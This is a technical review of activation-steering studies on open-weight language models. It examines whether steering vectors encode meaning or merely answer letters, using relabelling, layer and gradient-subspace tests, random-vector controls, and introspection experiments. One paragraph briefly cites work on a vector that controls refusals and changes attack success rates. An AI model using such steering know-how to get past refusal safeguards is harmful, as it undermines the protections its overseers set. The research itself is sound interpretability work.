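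To separate the effects of letters and rows, Gao and colleagues combined the six mappings with six display orders for the options and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 versions of every test question. They kept using the vectors made with A, B and C in the original order.

Changing the identifiers requires a rule for which ones count as the same. The team matched them by their place in the sequence, called the extraction index, so A corresponds to X and 1, B to Y and 2, and C to Z and 3. An option with index 3 can be called C, Z or 3, and can appear in any row.

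In the paper's worked example, the vector should again move answers from taboo to expected. The test prompt uses X for expected, Y for taboo and Z for normal, and lists them in the order Z, X, Y.

| Row | Identifier | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | 3 | normal |
| 2 | X | 1 | expected |
| 3 | Y | 2 | taboo |

A vector that follows the label should raise X relative to Y. At extraction, the target had index 3 and the source index 1, so a vector that follows the index should raise Z relative to X. The target was also in row 3 and the source in row 1, so a vector that follows the row should raise Y relative to Z.

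A single version like this one can't measure all three effects independently, because the differences X − Y, Z − X and Y − Z always sum to zero. If two are positive, the third must be negative. The test therefore needs the full set of 108 versions, across which each label appears equally often with each index and in each row.

### Checking that the models understand the new labels

A semantic-label effect could be weak because the model ignores the new answer key. If it still treats C as "expected", even a vector that perfectly represented the concept would raise C. Gao and colleagues therefore asked the unsteered models about the key itself, without any scenario, in questions such as "Which identifier means taboo?"

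Each combination of model, mapping and identifier set had nine questions, with three wordings for each of the three labels. A combination passed if the model got at least eight right and if, for every label, the correct identifier scored above the alternatives. Of the 72 combinations, 62 passed. Qwen and Gemma passed all of theirs. Llama failed two of six mappings with A/B/C and four of six with X/Y/Z, while Mistral failed one with A/B/C and three with X/Y/Z. All four models passed every mapping with 1/2/3.

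The main results use only the combinations that passed. This makes the results easier to interpret but slightly unbalances the design for Llama and Mistral, because some mappings are missing. When the failed combinations were included, the order of the effects was the same in every model.

The check is also narrow, because a model can answer correctly that X means "expected" when asked directly and still fail to apply the key when it has to judge a scenario at the same time.

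### One model follows the label

The table shows the average changes in log-likelihood margin over the combinations that passed. Unlike the earlier results, these have no random-vector effect subtracted.

| Model | Semantic-label effect | Extraction-index effect | Extraction-row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
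| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

In all four models, the index had a larger effect than the row. The row had little effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so the large effects in the six-mapping test came mostly from the letters. In these three models, the index also had a much larger effect than the label.

Qwen is the exception. Its semantic-label effect was the largest of its three effects, 0.65 above its extraction-index effect, and its row effect was also substantial. Qwen contributed about 70% of the semantic-label effect averaged over the four models, so the label effect in the pooled NormBank results may come largely from this one model.

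The exception did not hold in a separate test at the same layer, where the extraction-index effect was larger in Qwen too. That test used only A/B/C as identifiers and measured effects in probabilities, and either difference could explain the change in result.

The choice of identifiers generally made a large difference. The extraction-index effect with A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 was 2.66, 1.55 and 0.43 in Qwen, 4.68, 0.97 and 0.32 in Mistral, and 3.36, 0.28 and 0.42 in Gemma. A vector made with C still raised Z and 3 a little, but most of its effect depended on the letters used at extraction. "Extraction-index following" is a convenient name for this pattern, which Gao and colleagues explicitly say isn't evidence of an abstract index inside the model.

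### Answers without letters

The vectors also had an effect in a version of the test where the prompt listed the words "expected", "normal" and "taboo" as valid completions, with no identifiers. Steering raised the target word relative to the source word for every model and contrast, by 2.85 on average. A vector that only promoted letters should not have done this. Row position can't easily explain the effect either, because "expected" was first in this list but last when the vectors were extracted.

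But a vector could promote the word "expected" without making the model judge more behaviour to be expected. Gao and colleagues made another vector from prompts that named a label but contained no scenario, and it raised the target word by 2.62, nearly as much as the first vector did.

A further version avoided this problem by using invented words. The prompt explained that "dax" means taboo, "blicket" means normal and "wug" means expected, and the model had to answer with one of these words. All four models could decode this key, and steering again favoured the target for every model and contrast. The vector made from label names had little effect. This is better evidence that the original vectors carried some of the labels' meaning. However, the key introduced the invented words in the same order as the original options, so their order may have contributed to the effect.

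These results fit the additive picture. The vectors have a part that follows the label, and its effect is visible when no familiar letter competes with it. When familiar letters are present but stand for something else, the part that follows the letter usually has the larger effect.

### Two other datasets

Gao and colleagues repeated the six-mapping test on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They paired examples that share a first sentence, made the vectors with A for entailment, B for neutral and C for contradiction, and used the same layers and strength as on NormBank.

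Across the four models, the extraction-index effect was again positive under all five new mappings, ranging from 1.27 to 3.06. It was always larger than the semantic-label effect, which ranged from −0.47 to 2.53. In the three mappings that swap two labels, where a pure letter effect cancels out, the semantic-label effect averaged 1.6, compared with 0.9 on NormBank.

The results again differ between models in a way the pooled result does not show. The table gives each model's extraction-index advantage and its accuracy without steering, which is shown as a range over the six mappings. The NormBank advantages come from the 108-version test and the MNLI advantages from the five new mappings, so only their signs can be compared.

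| Model | NormBank accuracy | NormBank advantage | MNLI accuracy | MNLI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50–0.52 | −0.65 | 0.61–0.83 | −1.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45–0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42–0.53 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.43–0.51 | 1.67 | 0.36–0.45 | 2.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.46–0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.67 | 3.09 |

On MNLI, Qwen favoured the label under all five new mappings, and the other three models favoured the index under all five. Four models are too few to tell what makes Qwen different. Vectors may follow the meaning when the model understands the task, since Qwen was the most accurate model on both tasks. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation, because it was the second most accurate model on MNLI but had the largest preference for the index. The pooled MNLI result also depends partly on Gemma, since the index leads under only three of the five mappings when Gemma is excluded.

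Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good for this test, gave the opposite result. Pooled over the four models, the semantic-label effect was positive under all five new mappings, ranging from 0.07 to 0.20 in probability. It was always larger than the extraction-index effect, which ranged from −0.02 to 0.10.

It isn't clear that the task is the reason. The pairs in this dataset contrast different actions and don't hold the situation constant, and the strength was 1.0 instead of 0.8. Most importantly, Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma at middle layers here, and at later ones on the other two datasets. When they steered at the halfway point on NormBank, the pooled preference for the index disappeared there as well. Qwen's layer was the same on all three datasets, but its results already favoured the label on MNLI and in the 108-version test,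 so they can't show whether the task is the reason. Running Social Chemistry 101 at the later layers would settle this.

### Letter and label coincided when the vectors were made

Every extraction prompt in the NormBank experiment used the same mapping, so the vectors were likely to contain some letter difference. The experiment shows how large that difference was relative to the label part, but it doesn't show that contrastive activation addition always produces such vectors.

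Tan and colleagues randomised the letters before extraction to avoid this problem. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues averaged vectors from all six mappings, the extraction-index advantage fell in every model. Their main result therefore applies most directly to studies that extract and test a vector under the same fixed mapping.

Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and still found some steerability bias, so balancing doesn't guarantee a vector that works equally well for every letter. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on a different kind of vector, the Function Vector. Function Vectors average the outputs of a few selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. The prompts contain no option labels, so no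 label can coincide with the right answer during extraction.

For the test, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and then to the other. Let g₀ be the change in the margin of label 0 over label 1 when 0 is correct, and g₁ the change in the same margin when 1 is correct. They split the effect into

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

S is the part that follows the correct answer, and T is the part tied to the literal label. A vector that promoted the correct answer would give a positive g₀ and a negative g₁, and so a positive S. A vector that promoted label 0 whether or not it was correct would give equal g₀ and g₁, and so an S of zero.

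| Model | S | T | Unsteered model follows the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.315 | −1.094 | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.250 | 0.225 | 70.3% |

S was negative in both models, so on average steering moved them slightly away from whichever label marked the correct answer. In Qwen, the literal label mattered much more. The figures imply that g₀ was about −1.41 and g₁ about −0.78, so steering favoured label 1 under both assignments. S became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs that the unsteered model solved under both assignments, so confusion about the mapping doesn't explain the negative values.

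So a vector can favour a literal label even if no labels were present when it was made, possibly because the later layers turn almost any large disturbance into a preference for one label. In the two settings where Shih and colleagues compared sizes, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural activation difference they were meant to reproduce. There is no obvious reason to expect a vector that makes a model translate to promote the label of the right translation, so its failure to follow the correct answer is less informative than the same failure would be for a vector meant to represent a judgement.

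### When the unsteered model is often wrong

The unsteered models were not good at the NormBank task. Their accuracy, averaged over the six mappings, was between 0.47 and 0.51, compared with 0.33 for guessing. If a model can barely tell taboo from expected behaviour, a vector made from its activations may contain little about that distinction, and the letters could dominate because the vector contains little else.

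In reply, Gao and colleagues restricted the test to pairs that the models could solve. In one version, they kept only pairs for which the model classified both contexts correctly under all six A/B/C mappings, which left 309 distinct pairs out of 1,536. On these, the extraction-index effect was 1.46 and its advantage 0.43. Both figures stayed the same when they kept only the 175 pairs on which the models were most confident. On the 666 pairs that the models solved under the original mapping, the effect was 1.43 and the advantage 0.45. For all pairs, the advantage was 0.58.

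This shows that the preference for the index doesn't come from test questions that the models misunderstood. It doesn't fully answer the concern about the vectors, because the restriction applied only to the test questions and the vectors still came from training pairs that the models often misjudged. Making new vectors from training pairs that the models solved correctly would test whether a clearer judgement leads to a larger label part.

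Low accuracy also matters because there is a rival explanation for steering that has the opposite of its intended effect. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that such vectors amplify whichever answer the model already prefers. They made vectors by subtracting the activations of wrong answers from those of correct ones, and tested them on Gemma-3-4B-PT with questions about social bias and safety. The same vector at the same strength helped the correct answer more when the unsteered model had given that answer the higher probability, and helped the wrong answer more when the unsteered model had preferred the wrong one.

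An amplifier of this kind could look like a letter vector. Suppose a model has no clear answer and a slight bias towards C, so it favours C under every mapping. Steering would then make C more likely each time, even if the vector contained nothing about letters. Amplification could also explain some of the reversals that Tan and colleagues found.

On the 309 solved pairs, the model picks the correct label wherever it appears, so the letter it picks changes with the mapping. A vector that only amplified the model's existing preference would raise a different letter each time, and the average extraction-index effect should be close to zero. The average was 1.46, so amplification can't explain the whole NormBank result. It may still contribute on the other pairs, and Yu and colleagues tested for this effect in only one model, a base model without instruction tuning.

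### Testing the vector where the model is already right

Another way to test a fixed vector is to keep the answer names and use questions with a different correct answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* does this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered "entailment" to every question in a set of logic puzzles. That answer was correct when the question was whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong when it was whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice".

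A vector made by subtracting failures from successes corrected the model's answers to all the contradiction questions when the researchers applied it only to those. When they applied the same vector to the entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of them. A vector that repaired the model's reasoning should not have lowered accuracy on the entailment questions.

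The test needs no new answer key, so it also works for models that would fail a competence check. But it requires related questions that the model already answers well. A second model in the study, from the Qwen family, scored only 45.2% on the entailment questions before steering, which is too low for a fair test. The result also doesn't show whether the vector promotes the word "contradiction" or makes the model detect contradictions where there are none, since either would sharply lower accuracy on the entailment questions. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to rename the contradiction answer and apply the same vector again.

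## Where in the model the answer-letter effect arises

Relabelling shows that a vector promotes a letter, but not where in the model this effect arises. To look for the source in their NormBank vectors, Gao and colleagues changed the layer, then changed the token from which they read the vector, and finally split the vector into two parts. Margins here are in probabilities, so the effects are numerically much smaller than the log-likelihood effects above. Unless stated otherwise, figures are averages over the four models and the five new mappings.

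### Earlier and later layers

Vectors from different layers differ in length, so Gao and colleagues rescaled each one to the length of the vector from three quarters of the way through the model. They added each vector at the layer they had read it from.

| Depth | Gain under the original mapping | Extraction-index effect | Extraction-index advantage | Implied semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
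| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 | −0.048 |

The last column is the extraction-index effect minus the advantage. In two other tests by the same team, the label effect at 75% depth was about +0.02, so the small negative values are best read as roughly zero.

Steering follows the label more than the letter halfway through the model, but follows the letter almost entirely at 75% depth. Researchers can't detect this change from the gain under the original mapping, which is nearly the same at the first two depths even though the extraction-index effect doubles between them. A researcher who chose the layer with the largest gain would choose the one at 75% depth, where the letter effect is also largest.

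The advantage is already positive at 62.5% depth in Llama and Mistral, but only later in Qwen and Gemma. The general pattern fits the two-stage account of Wong and colleagues, in which the model converts its choice into a letter in late layers. Because the layer where the vector was read and the layer where it was added changed together, the test doesn't show whether later vectors contain more letter information or whether later layers respond to any vector mainly by changing the letters. Vectors of equal length can also disturb layers by different amounts, since some layers are more sensitive than others.

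### Before the options appear

The usual vector comes from the pre-answer position, after the options. Gao and colleagues made a second vector from the last token of the scenario. At that point, the model has processed the description of a chef cooking on a boat but none of the options. They added both vectors at the pre-answer position.

| Where they read the vector | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
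|---|---|---|
| Pre-answer position | 0.218 | 0.017 |
| End of scenario | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| End of scenario, rescaled to the pre-answer length | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The letter effect fell by 98.3% with the scenario-end vector, but this vector had little effect of any kind. Its label effect was also near zero, and its overall effect on the answer probabilities was 91.5% smaller. Adding it at the end of the scenario, where it came from, didn't help. The drop in the letter effect therefore doesn't show that the scenario-end vector is a purer vector for social norms.

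The letter effect predictably disappears, because no letter stands for anything until the options appear. The lack of a label effect is more informative, but the model may still have information about the norm at that point. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied unsteered models that read 60 descriptions of patients and judged how urgently each patient needed care. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features from a large set. A probe on the features active during the description separated emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00.

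The probe at the last token before a multiple-choice answer did worse than the one that used each feature's peak over many tokens. At that last token, in both Gemma models, the features most active on the answer instructions made up over 91% of the total absolute direct contribution to the letter logits. The comparison between the probes is a little unfair because the second had only one token to use. Still, a model can hold information in the middle of a prompt that a vector read there fails to turn into an answer.

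Ye and colleagues found that vectors steer free text best when read just before the behaviour begins. To test what makes vectors from weaker sources work, they took vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer and removed the component along a direction obtained from pre-answer states. Steering success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen. Much of these vectors' effect apparently came from a signal that the model was about to produce the behaviour.

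Pre-answer states also contain much that is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the wording of the last question. Ye and colleagues removed it by running the end of each prompt on its own, without the instruction and examples that call for the behaviour, and subtracting the resulting state. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success of averaged vectors from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen. This method probably wouldn't remove a letter effect, because it cancels what the two prompts share, and the preference for C over A appears only when the model has a scenario to judge.

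### Splitting the vector with gradients

For their third test, Gao and colleagues separated the part of each vector that can influence the letters from the rest.

1. For each training prompt, compute the gradients of the logit differences between A and B, A and C, and B and C with respect to the pre-answer activation. Each gradient is the direction that raises one letter over another fastest.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix G.
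3. Apply singular value decomposition, G = LΣRᵀ. The columns of R are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the gradients they account for.
4. Keep the first r columns as a matrix U. The team chose the smallest r from 2, 4, 8 and 16 that captured at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from separate validation prompts.
5. Split the steering vector v into v∥ = UUᵀv, which lies within these directions, and v⊥ = v − v∥, which is perpendicular to them.

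Three letters have only two independent logit differences, since C − A is the sum of C − B and B − A. Two directions would be enough if the gradients were the same for every prompt, but Llama needed 4, Mistral and Gemma each needed 8, and Qwen needed 16.

| Vector added | Share of squared length | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
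| Letter-sensitive part, v∥ | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Remainder, v⊥ | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The letter-sensitive part of the vector kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect, and the remainder kept 1.0%. Scaling the remainder up to the full vector's length left its effect at 0.003, while scaling up the letter-sensitive part in the same way raised its effect to 0.390.

### How much of the result is built in

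These percentages look more surprising than they are. For a small addition, the change in a letter-logit difference with gradient g is approximately

α g·v = α g·v∥ + α g·v⊥

Since U captures most of each gradient, g·v⊥ is small for almost any v. For example, if g = (1, 0) and v = (0.4, 0.92), the part of v along g has only 16% of v's squared length but produces the whole effect. The approximation held fairly well at the strength Gao and colleagues used, where predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.83.

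Most of a vector's length often has little effect as well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the models' behaviour barely changed.

In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed from their steering vectors the directions along which activations vary in many tasks during generation, which they identified without using letter gradients. Removing these directions left 81% of the average effect on a task with yes/no answers and 94% on one with true/false answers, and it increased the effect on a sentiment task by about half. The near-total loss in Gao and colleagues' test is therefore due in large part to choosing directions by their influence on the letters.

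Some of the findings did not have to come out as they did:

- A random vector with no preferred direction would have less than half a percent of its squared length in 16 of several thousand dimensions. The steering vectors had 15.4%.
- Random vectors inside the letter-sensitive subspace disturbed the answers almost as much overall, but their extraction-index effect was only 0.009. The steering vectors point in a particular direction within the subspace.
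- The directions came from gradients for A, B and C, yet the letter-sensitive part kept 95.0% of the full vector's effect with X, Y and Z, and 83.3% with 1, 2 and 3. The full effect was itself much weaker with these identifiers.

The gradients also help show whether any fixed vector could have followed the label at this layer. If C − A had the same gradient whether C stood for "expected" or "taboo", every vector would change C − A by the same amount under both mappings, which is a pure letter effect. A vector can follow the label only if the gradient changes with the mapping. If the gradient changes little in late layers, some of the letter effect comes from the layer itself, and a better vector could only partly avoid it.

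### A vector made only from gradients

Gao and colleagues also averaged the gradients that favour the original target letter over the original source letter, and used the average as a steering vector with the same length as the CAA vector. Its extraction-index effect was 0.417, compared with 0.215 for CAA, and its advantage was 0.526. This vector is made without comparing taboo and expected scenarios, but under the original mapping, steering with it would presumably look successful.

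The gradient vector's larger effect is expected, since the gradient is the direction that raises the margin fastest. The gradient vector had a cosine similarity of 0.33 to the full CAA vector and 0.85 to its letter-sensitive part. So the CAA vector contains something close to a letter gradient, along with much else.

A direction with a larger effect isn't necessarily a better account of what the model represents. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a related result for activation patching. To first order, the effects of a change's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. In their two-dimensional example, the whole change has an effect of 1, one part has an effect of 1.207, and the rest has −0.207.

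For added vectors, the effects of the two parts also sum to the effect of the full vector. In Llama, the letter-sensitive part had an effect of 0.167 and the remainder had an effect of −0.006, for a total of 0.161. The letter-sensitive part has a slightly larger effect than the full vector only because it excludes the remainder's small negative effect.

### From directions to a circuit

Gao and colleagues state that they have not identified a complete circuit, which would specify which attention heads and MLPs write to these directions and which read from them. Research on unsteered models offers some candidate components. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer contributed noticeably to any answer symbol, and that some of these heads were specific to particular letters. The MLPs mostly raised all the options together.

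*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined "Correct Letter" heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model. These heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer, and three dimensions are enough to describe how they find it. Those dimensions seem to combine a general feature for "nth item in a list" with a narrower one for the label's identity. If steering acts through such heads, that could explain why a vector made with C also raises Z and 3, but by less.

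A vector added at the last token could redirect such heads to another option, or it could make a letter more likely without acting through them. Freezing the attention weights at their unsteered values would show which happens. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) did this for a vector that controls refusals and found that freezing the weights had little effect. Blocking the vector's influence on the content that the heads copy, or its direct influence on the MLPs, changed the rate of successful attacks by at least 45%. These results may not hold for answer letters, because answering with a letter, unlike refusing, depends on finding an option in a list.

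*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along a single direction can activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. A direction that changes the answer letter when researchers add it may therefore play little part when the model answers without steering.

### What remains without the letters

Removing the letter-sensitive part reduced the label effect from 0.018 to 0.006, so that part was not hiding a larger label effect. But this is a poor test of whether the remainder contains any meaning, because the models had to answer with letters and the remainder, by construction, has almost no effect on which letter they choose. Scoring the remainder on answers in words would be fairer.

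Averaging out the letters works better. Gao and colleagues made a vector under each of the six mappings, averaged them, and rescaled the average to the original vector's length. They tested this mapping-balanced vector on all 108 versions of the test. The table shows the extraction-index advantage in log likelihood (negative values favour the label).

| Model | Original vector | Mapping-balanced vector |
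|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.655 | −2.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.482 | −0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.671 | 0.171 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.822 | −0.862 |
| Average | 0.580 | −0.956 |

Llama and Gemma switched from following the index to following the label, and Mistral nearly did. All four models were steered at the same late layers as before, so the gradients there must change with the mapping to some extent. However, the balanced vector was easy to test well on, because the test used the same six mappings that the vector was made from.

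After balancing, the gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26 under the original mapping and rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models answered with the label words. The vector's length can explain nearly all of that rise, so it isn't evidence that balancing strengthened the label part. The average was only about 0.75 times as long as the vectors that went into it, so the team lengthened it by about a third, which alone would raise 2.85 to about 3.8. The 1.26 is also roughly what lengthening would produce, since the six-mapping results suggested a label part of about 1.0, which becomes about 1.35 when lengthened by a third. Balancing seems to have removed most of the letter part and left the label part much as it was.

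Averaging cancelled about 44% of the original vectors' squared length (1 − 0.747²), which is the share that depended on the mapping. This is far more than the 15.4% in the letter-sensitive part, so much of what changes with the mapping has little direct influence on the letters.

A vector that follows the label still doesn't improve the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped the models rank two contexts of the same behaviour, such as favouring "expected" more strongly for the chef than for the engineer. With the original answer letters, the share of correctly ranked pairs changed by −1.48 percentage points for the original vector and −0.43 for the balanced one, relative to random vectors. In three other answer formats, the changes were between −0.73 and −0.17 points for both vectors. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the same vector is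 applied in both contexts and should raise both scores for "expected" by similar amounts.

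## Comparison conditions for a steering effect

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its answers. To show that an effect is specific to a particular steering vector, researchers compare it with the effects of other vectors, usually random ones. They can also check whether steering has changed the model's responses more generally, for example by making it say "yes" more often. Each comparison rules out a different explanation, but a vector can pass several of them even if it only makes the model favor a particular option letter, such as "A".

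### Random directions of the same length

Gao and colleagues made five random vectors for every model and contrast. They drew each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution, rescaled the vectors to the length of the steering vector, and used the same five for all questions and mappings. If g(v) is the change in margin from the steering vector, and g(r₁) to g(r₅) are the changes from the random vectors, then

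random-adjusted effect = g(v) − [g(r₁) + g(r₂) + g(r₃) + g(r₄) + g(r₅)] / 5

Suppose steering raises the margin by 4.8, and the random vectors change it by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The average random change is 0.2, so the adjusted effect is 4.6.

The average effect of random vectors tends to be small even if single vectors have large effects, because a random vector r is as likely as its opposite, −r, and their effects cancel to a first approximation. Subtracting this average therefore mostly removes effects that any disturbance of that size would have, such as making the answer probabilities more equal.

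To find out whether a steering vector is unusual, it is better to compare it with the random vectors one at a time. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, did this for vectors meant to reduce social bias. On questions about age, their vector changed the rate of stereotyped answers by −0.030, while 20 random vectors changed it by 0.002 ± 0.007. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random vectors that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random vectors)

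which came to 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 vectors. With five, the lowest is 0.17. On questions about religion, p was 0.2, and Li and colleagues concluded that the vector was no better than a random one. But 0.2 is not a multiple of 1/21, so they apparently used a different number of random vectors there. If they used only four, 0.2 would be the best possible result.

A letter vector easily has a larger effect than random vectors, which barely favour one letter over another. Gao and colleagues made a vector containing only the letters by taking the difference between the output weights used to compute the target and source letters' logits. At the same length as the CAA vector, it had an extraction-index effect of 0.152 in probability, compared with 0.215 for CAA. Under the original mapping, that push towards the target letter would count as successful steering. The gain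 of 4.63 on NormBank, most of which disappeared when the letters changed, was also adjusted for the effect of random vectors.

### Random directions that resemble activations

Gaussian vectors can be too easy to beat, because most of their length lies along directions in which the model's activations hardly vary. For a stricter comparison, Gao and colleagues combined real activations at random:

r = [ε₁(h₁ − h̄) + … + εₙ(hₙ − h̄)] / √(n − 1)

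Here h₁ to hₙ are training activations, h̄ is their mean, and each ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. These vectors have, on average, the same covariance as the activations, so they vary most in the directions in which the activations vary most. The comparison rules out the possibility that any disturbance along common activation patterns would have the same effect.

The team compared the letter-sensitive part of each steering vector with these random vectors, which disturbed the answers almost as much but had hardly any average effect on the target letter. Since a random vector that favours C and one that favours A cancel in the average, this shows that the steering vector pushes consistently in one direction, though that direction still favours a letter.

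Shuffling the training labels is a closely related comparison. Researchers randomly swap which prompt in each pair counts as positive and then make the vector as usual. With dᵢ for the difference in pair i and sᵢ for a random sign, the result is

v (shuffled) = (s₁d₁ + … + s_N d_N) / N

A vector computed from shuffled labels is also a random combination of real activations. Steering with it tests whether averaging these activations produces an effective vector even when the labels are meaningless. If the true differences don't share a direction, the shuffled vector is about 1/√N as long as a typical difference, or 1/45 for 2,048 pairs, so it must be scaled up for a fair comparison. Shuffling can't reveal a letter effect in the NormBank vectors, because "Expected" always had the letter C during extraction and swapping the labels breaks the vector's connection to both "Expected" and C.

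### The same vector with its sign reversed

Reversing a vector's sign preserves its length and the layers it acts on. If the original and reversed vectors both raise the target's margin, the effect comes from disturbing the activations and not from the vector's direction.

Gao and colleagues applied this test to an ITI-style method, which adds directions to selected attention heads. In the three models where the method worked on validation data, it raised the target's margin by 7.54 relative to random directions under the original mapping. The margin differed by 14.13 between the correct and reversed signs. If random directions have little effect, the reversed sign must have lowered the margin by about 6.6. The sign-dependent part of the effect is then 14.13 / 2, or about 7.1, and the rest is about 0.5.

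A vector that encodes answer letters would also have the opposite effect when reversed, so if it favours C over A, its reverse favours A over C. When Gao and colleagues relabelled the answers, the ITI directions also followed the letters more than the labels.

For some methods, reversing the vector does nothing at all. Li and colleagues don't add their vector w but change the activation's component along it:

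h ← h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Replacing ŵ with −ŵ introduces two minus signs, which cancel, so a "reversed" run would be identical to the original. The sign of α has to change instead. Although the method's name is projection removal, it removes the component only when α is 1. At the strength of 8 that the team mostly used, it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

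### A general shift towards "yes"

Random vectors are a poor check on whether steering has made a model say "yes" to everything, because most of them don't favour "yes". Asking the steered model unrelated questions with known answers is a more direct test.

vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, used such questions in an experiment on whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect a steering vector in its own earlier activations. The vector stood for "cat" or "bread" and was active only while the model processed the first user message and a prewritten reply. vgel then removed it, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes" after "The answer is". The control questions had the answer "no", for example "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

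The table shows the results for the cat vector at strength 20. The last column, calculated from vgel's percentages, is the change in the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), which equals the change in the logit margin.

| Question and prompt | "Yes" without the vector | "Yes" with it | Change in logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, short prompt | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Detection, long text about introspection | 0.757% | 53.125% | 5.0 |
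| Detection, same text with the wrong injection site | 3.296% | 22.266% | 2.1 |
| Detection, filler text of equal length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 5.4 |
| Control questions, long text about introspection | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 1.6 |

vgel concluded from the percentages that the vector caused no significant shift towards "yes" on the control questions. In logits, the shift is about a third as large as on the detection question, although rounding leaves a range of roughly 1.1 to 2.4. *Introspection or entropy?* makes this general point about controls based on probabilities: the same change in logits looks tiny when "yes" starts near zero and enormous when the model is close to undecided. The post recommends subtracting the baseline for each question and then comparing the changes, which here gives 5.0 − 1.6 = 3.4.

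A general shift towards "yes" therefore doesn't explain vgel's main result. If the vector had raised the margin on the detection question by only 1.6, the probability of "yes" would have risen from 0.8% to about 4%, not 53%. The vector also didn't shrink every margin towards zero by the same proportion. If it had, the margins on the control questions would have moved more than the margin on the detection question, because they started further from zero.

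On the logit scale, the vector shifted the margin just as much with filler text as with the information about introspection. This weakens another of vgel's conclusions, which credited most of the increase in "yes" to the information because "yes" reached only 4% with the filler. The information seems to have made "yes" more likely before steering, without making the model more sensitive to the vector.

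Much stronger steering removes the difference in "yes" rates between the detection question and the control questions. With the bread vector at strength 500 and the short prompt, the model said "yes" about half the time to either kind of question.

Other experiments found the same problem at less extreme settings. *Introspection or confusion?* varied the steering layer and strength in Mistral 22B and found the same pattern for the detection question and a control question. Its author attributes this to noise that affects every yes/no question. *Introspection or entropy?* found that the vectors made open-weight models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but it left the vector active while the model answered. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) conclude that steering confounds yes/no detection in small models by biasing the answer.

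Asking the model which concept the experimenters added avoids the problem, since a push towards "yes" wouldn't help it name the concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the later paper on vgel's experiment, the injected concept and the concept that the model reported shared up to 1.05 bits of information, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification of the nine concepts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open-weight models could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

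### When a model stops answering

Steering can also make a model choose "unknown" more often, which alone improves some bias scores. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, asks questions such as "Who probably has an okay memory?" with three options: a member of a stereotyped group, a member of another group, and an "unknown" option such as "can't be determined". "Unknown" is correct in ambiguous contexts, where the text doesn't settle the question, but not in disambiguated contexts, where the text identifies the right person.

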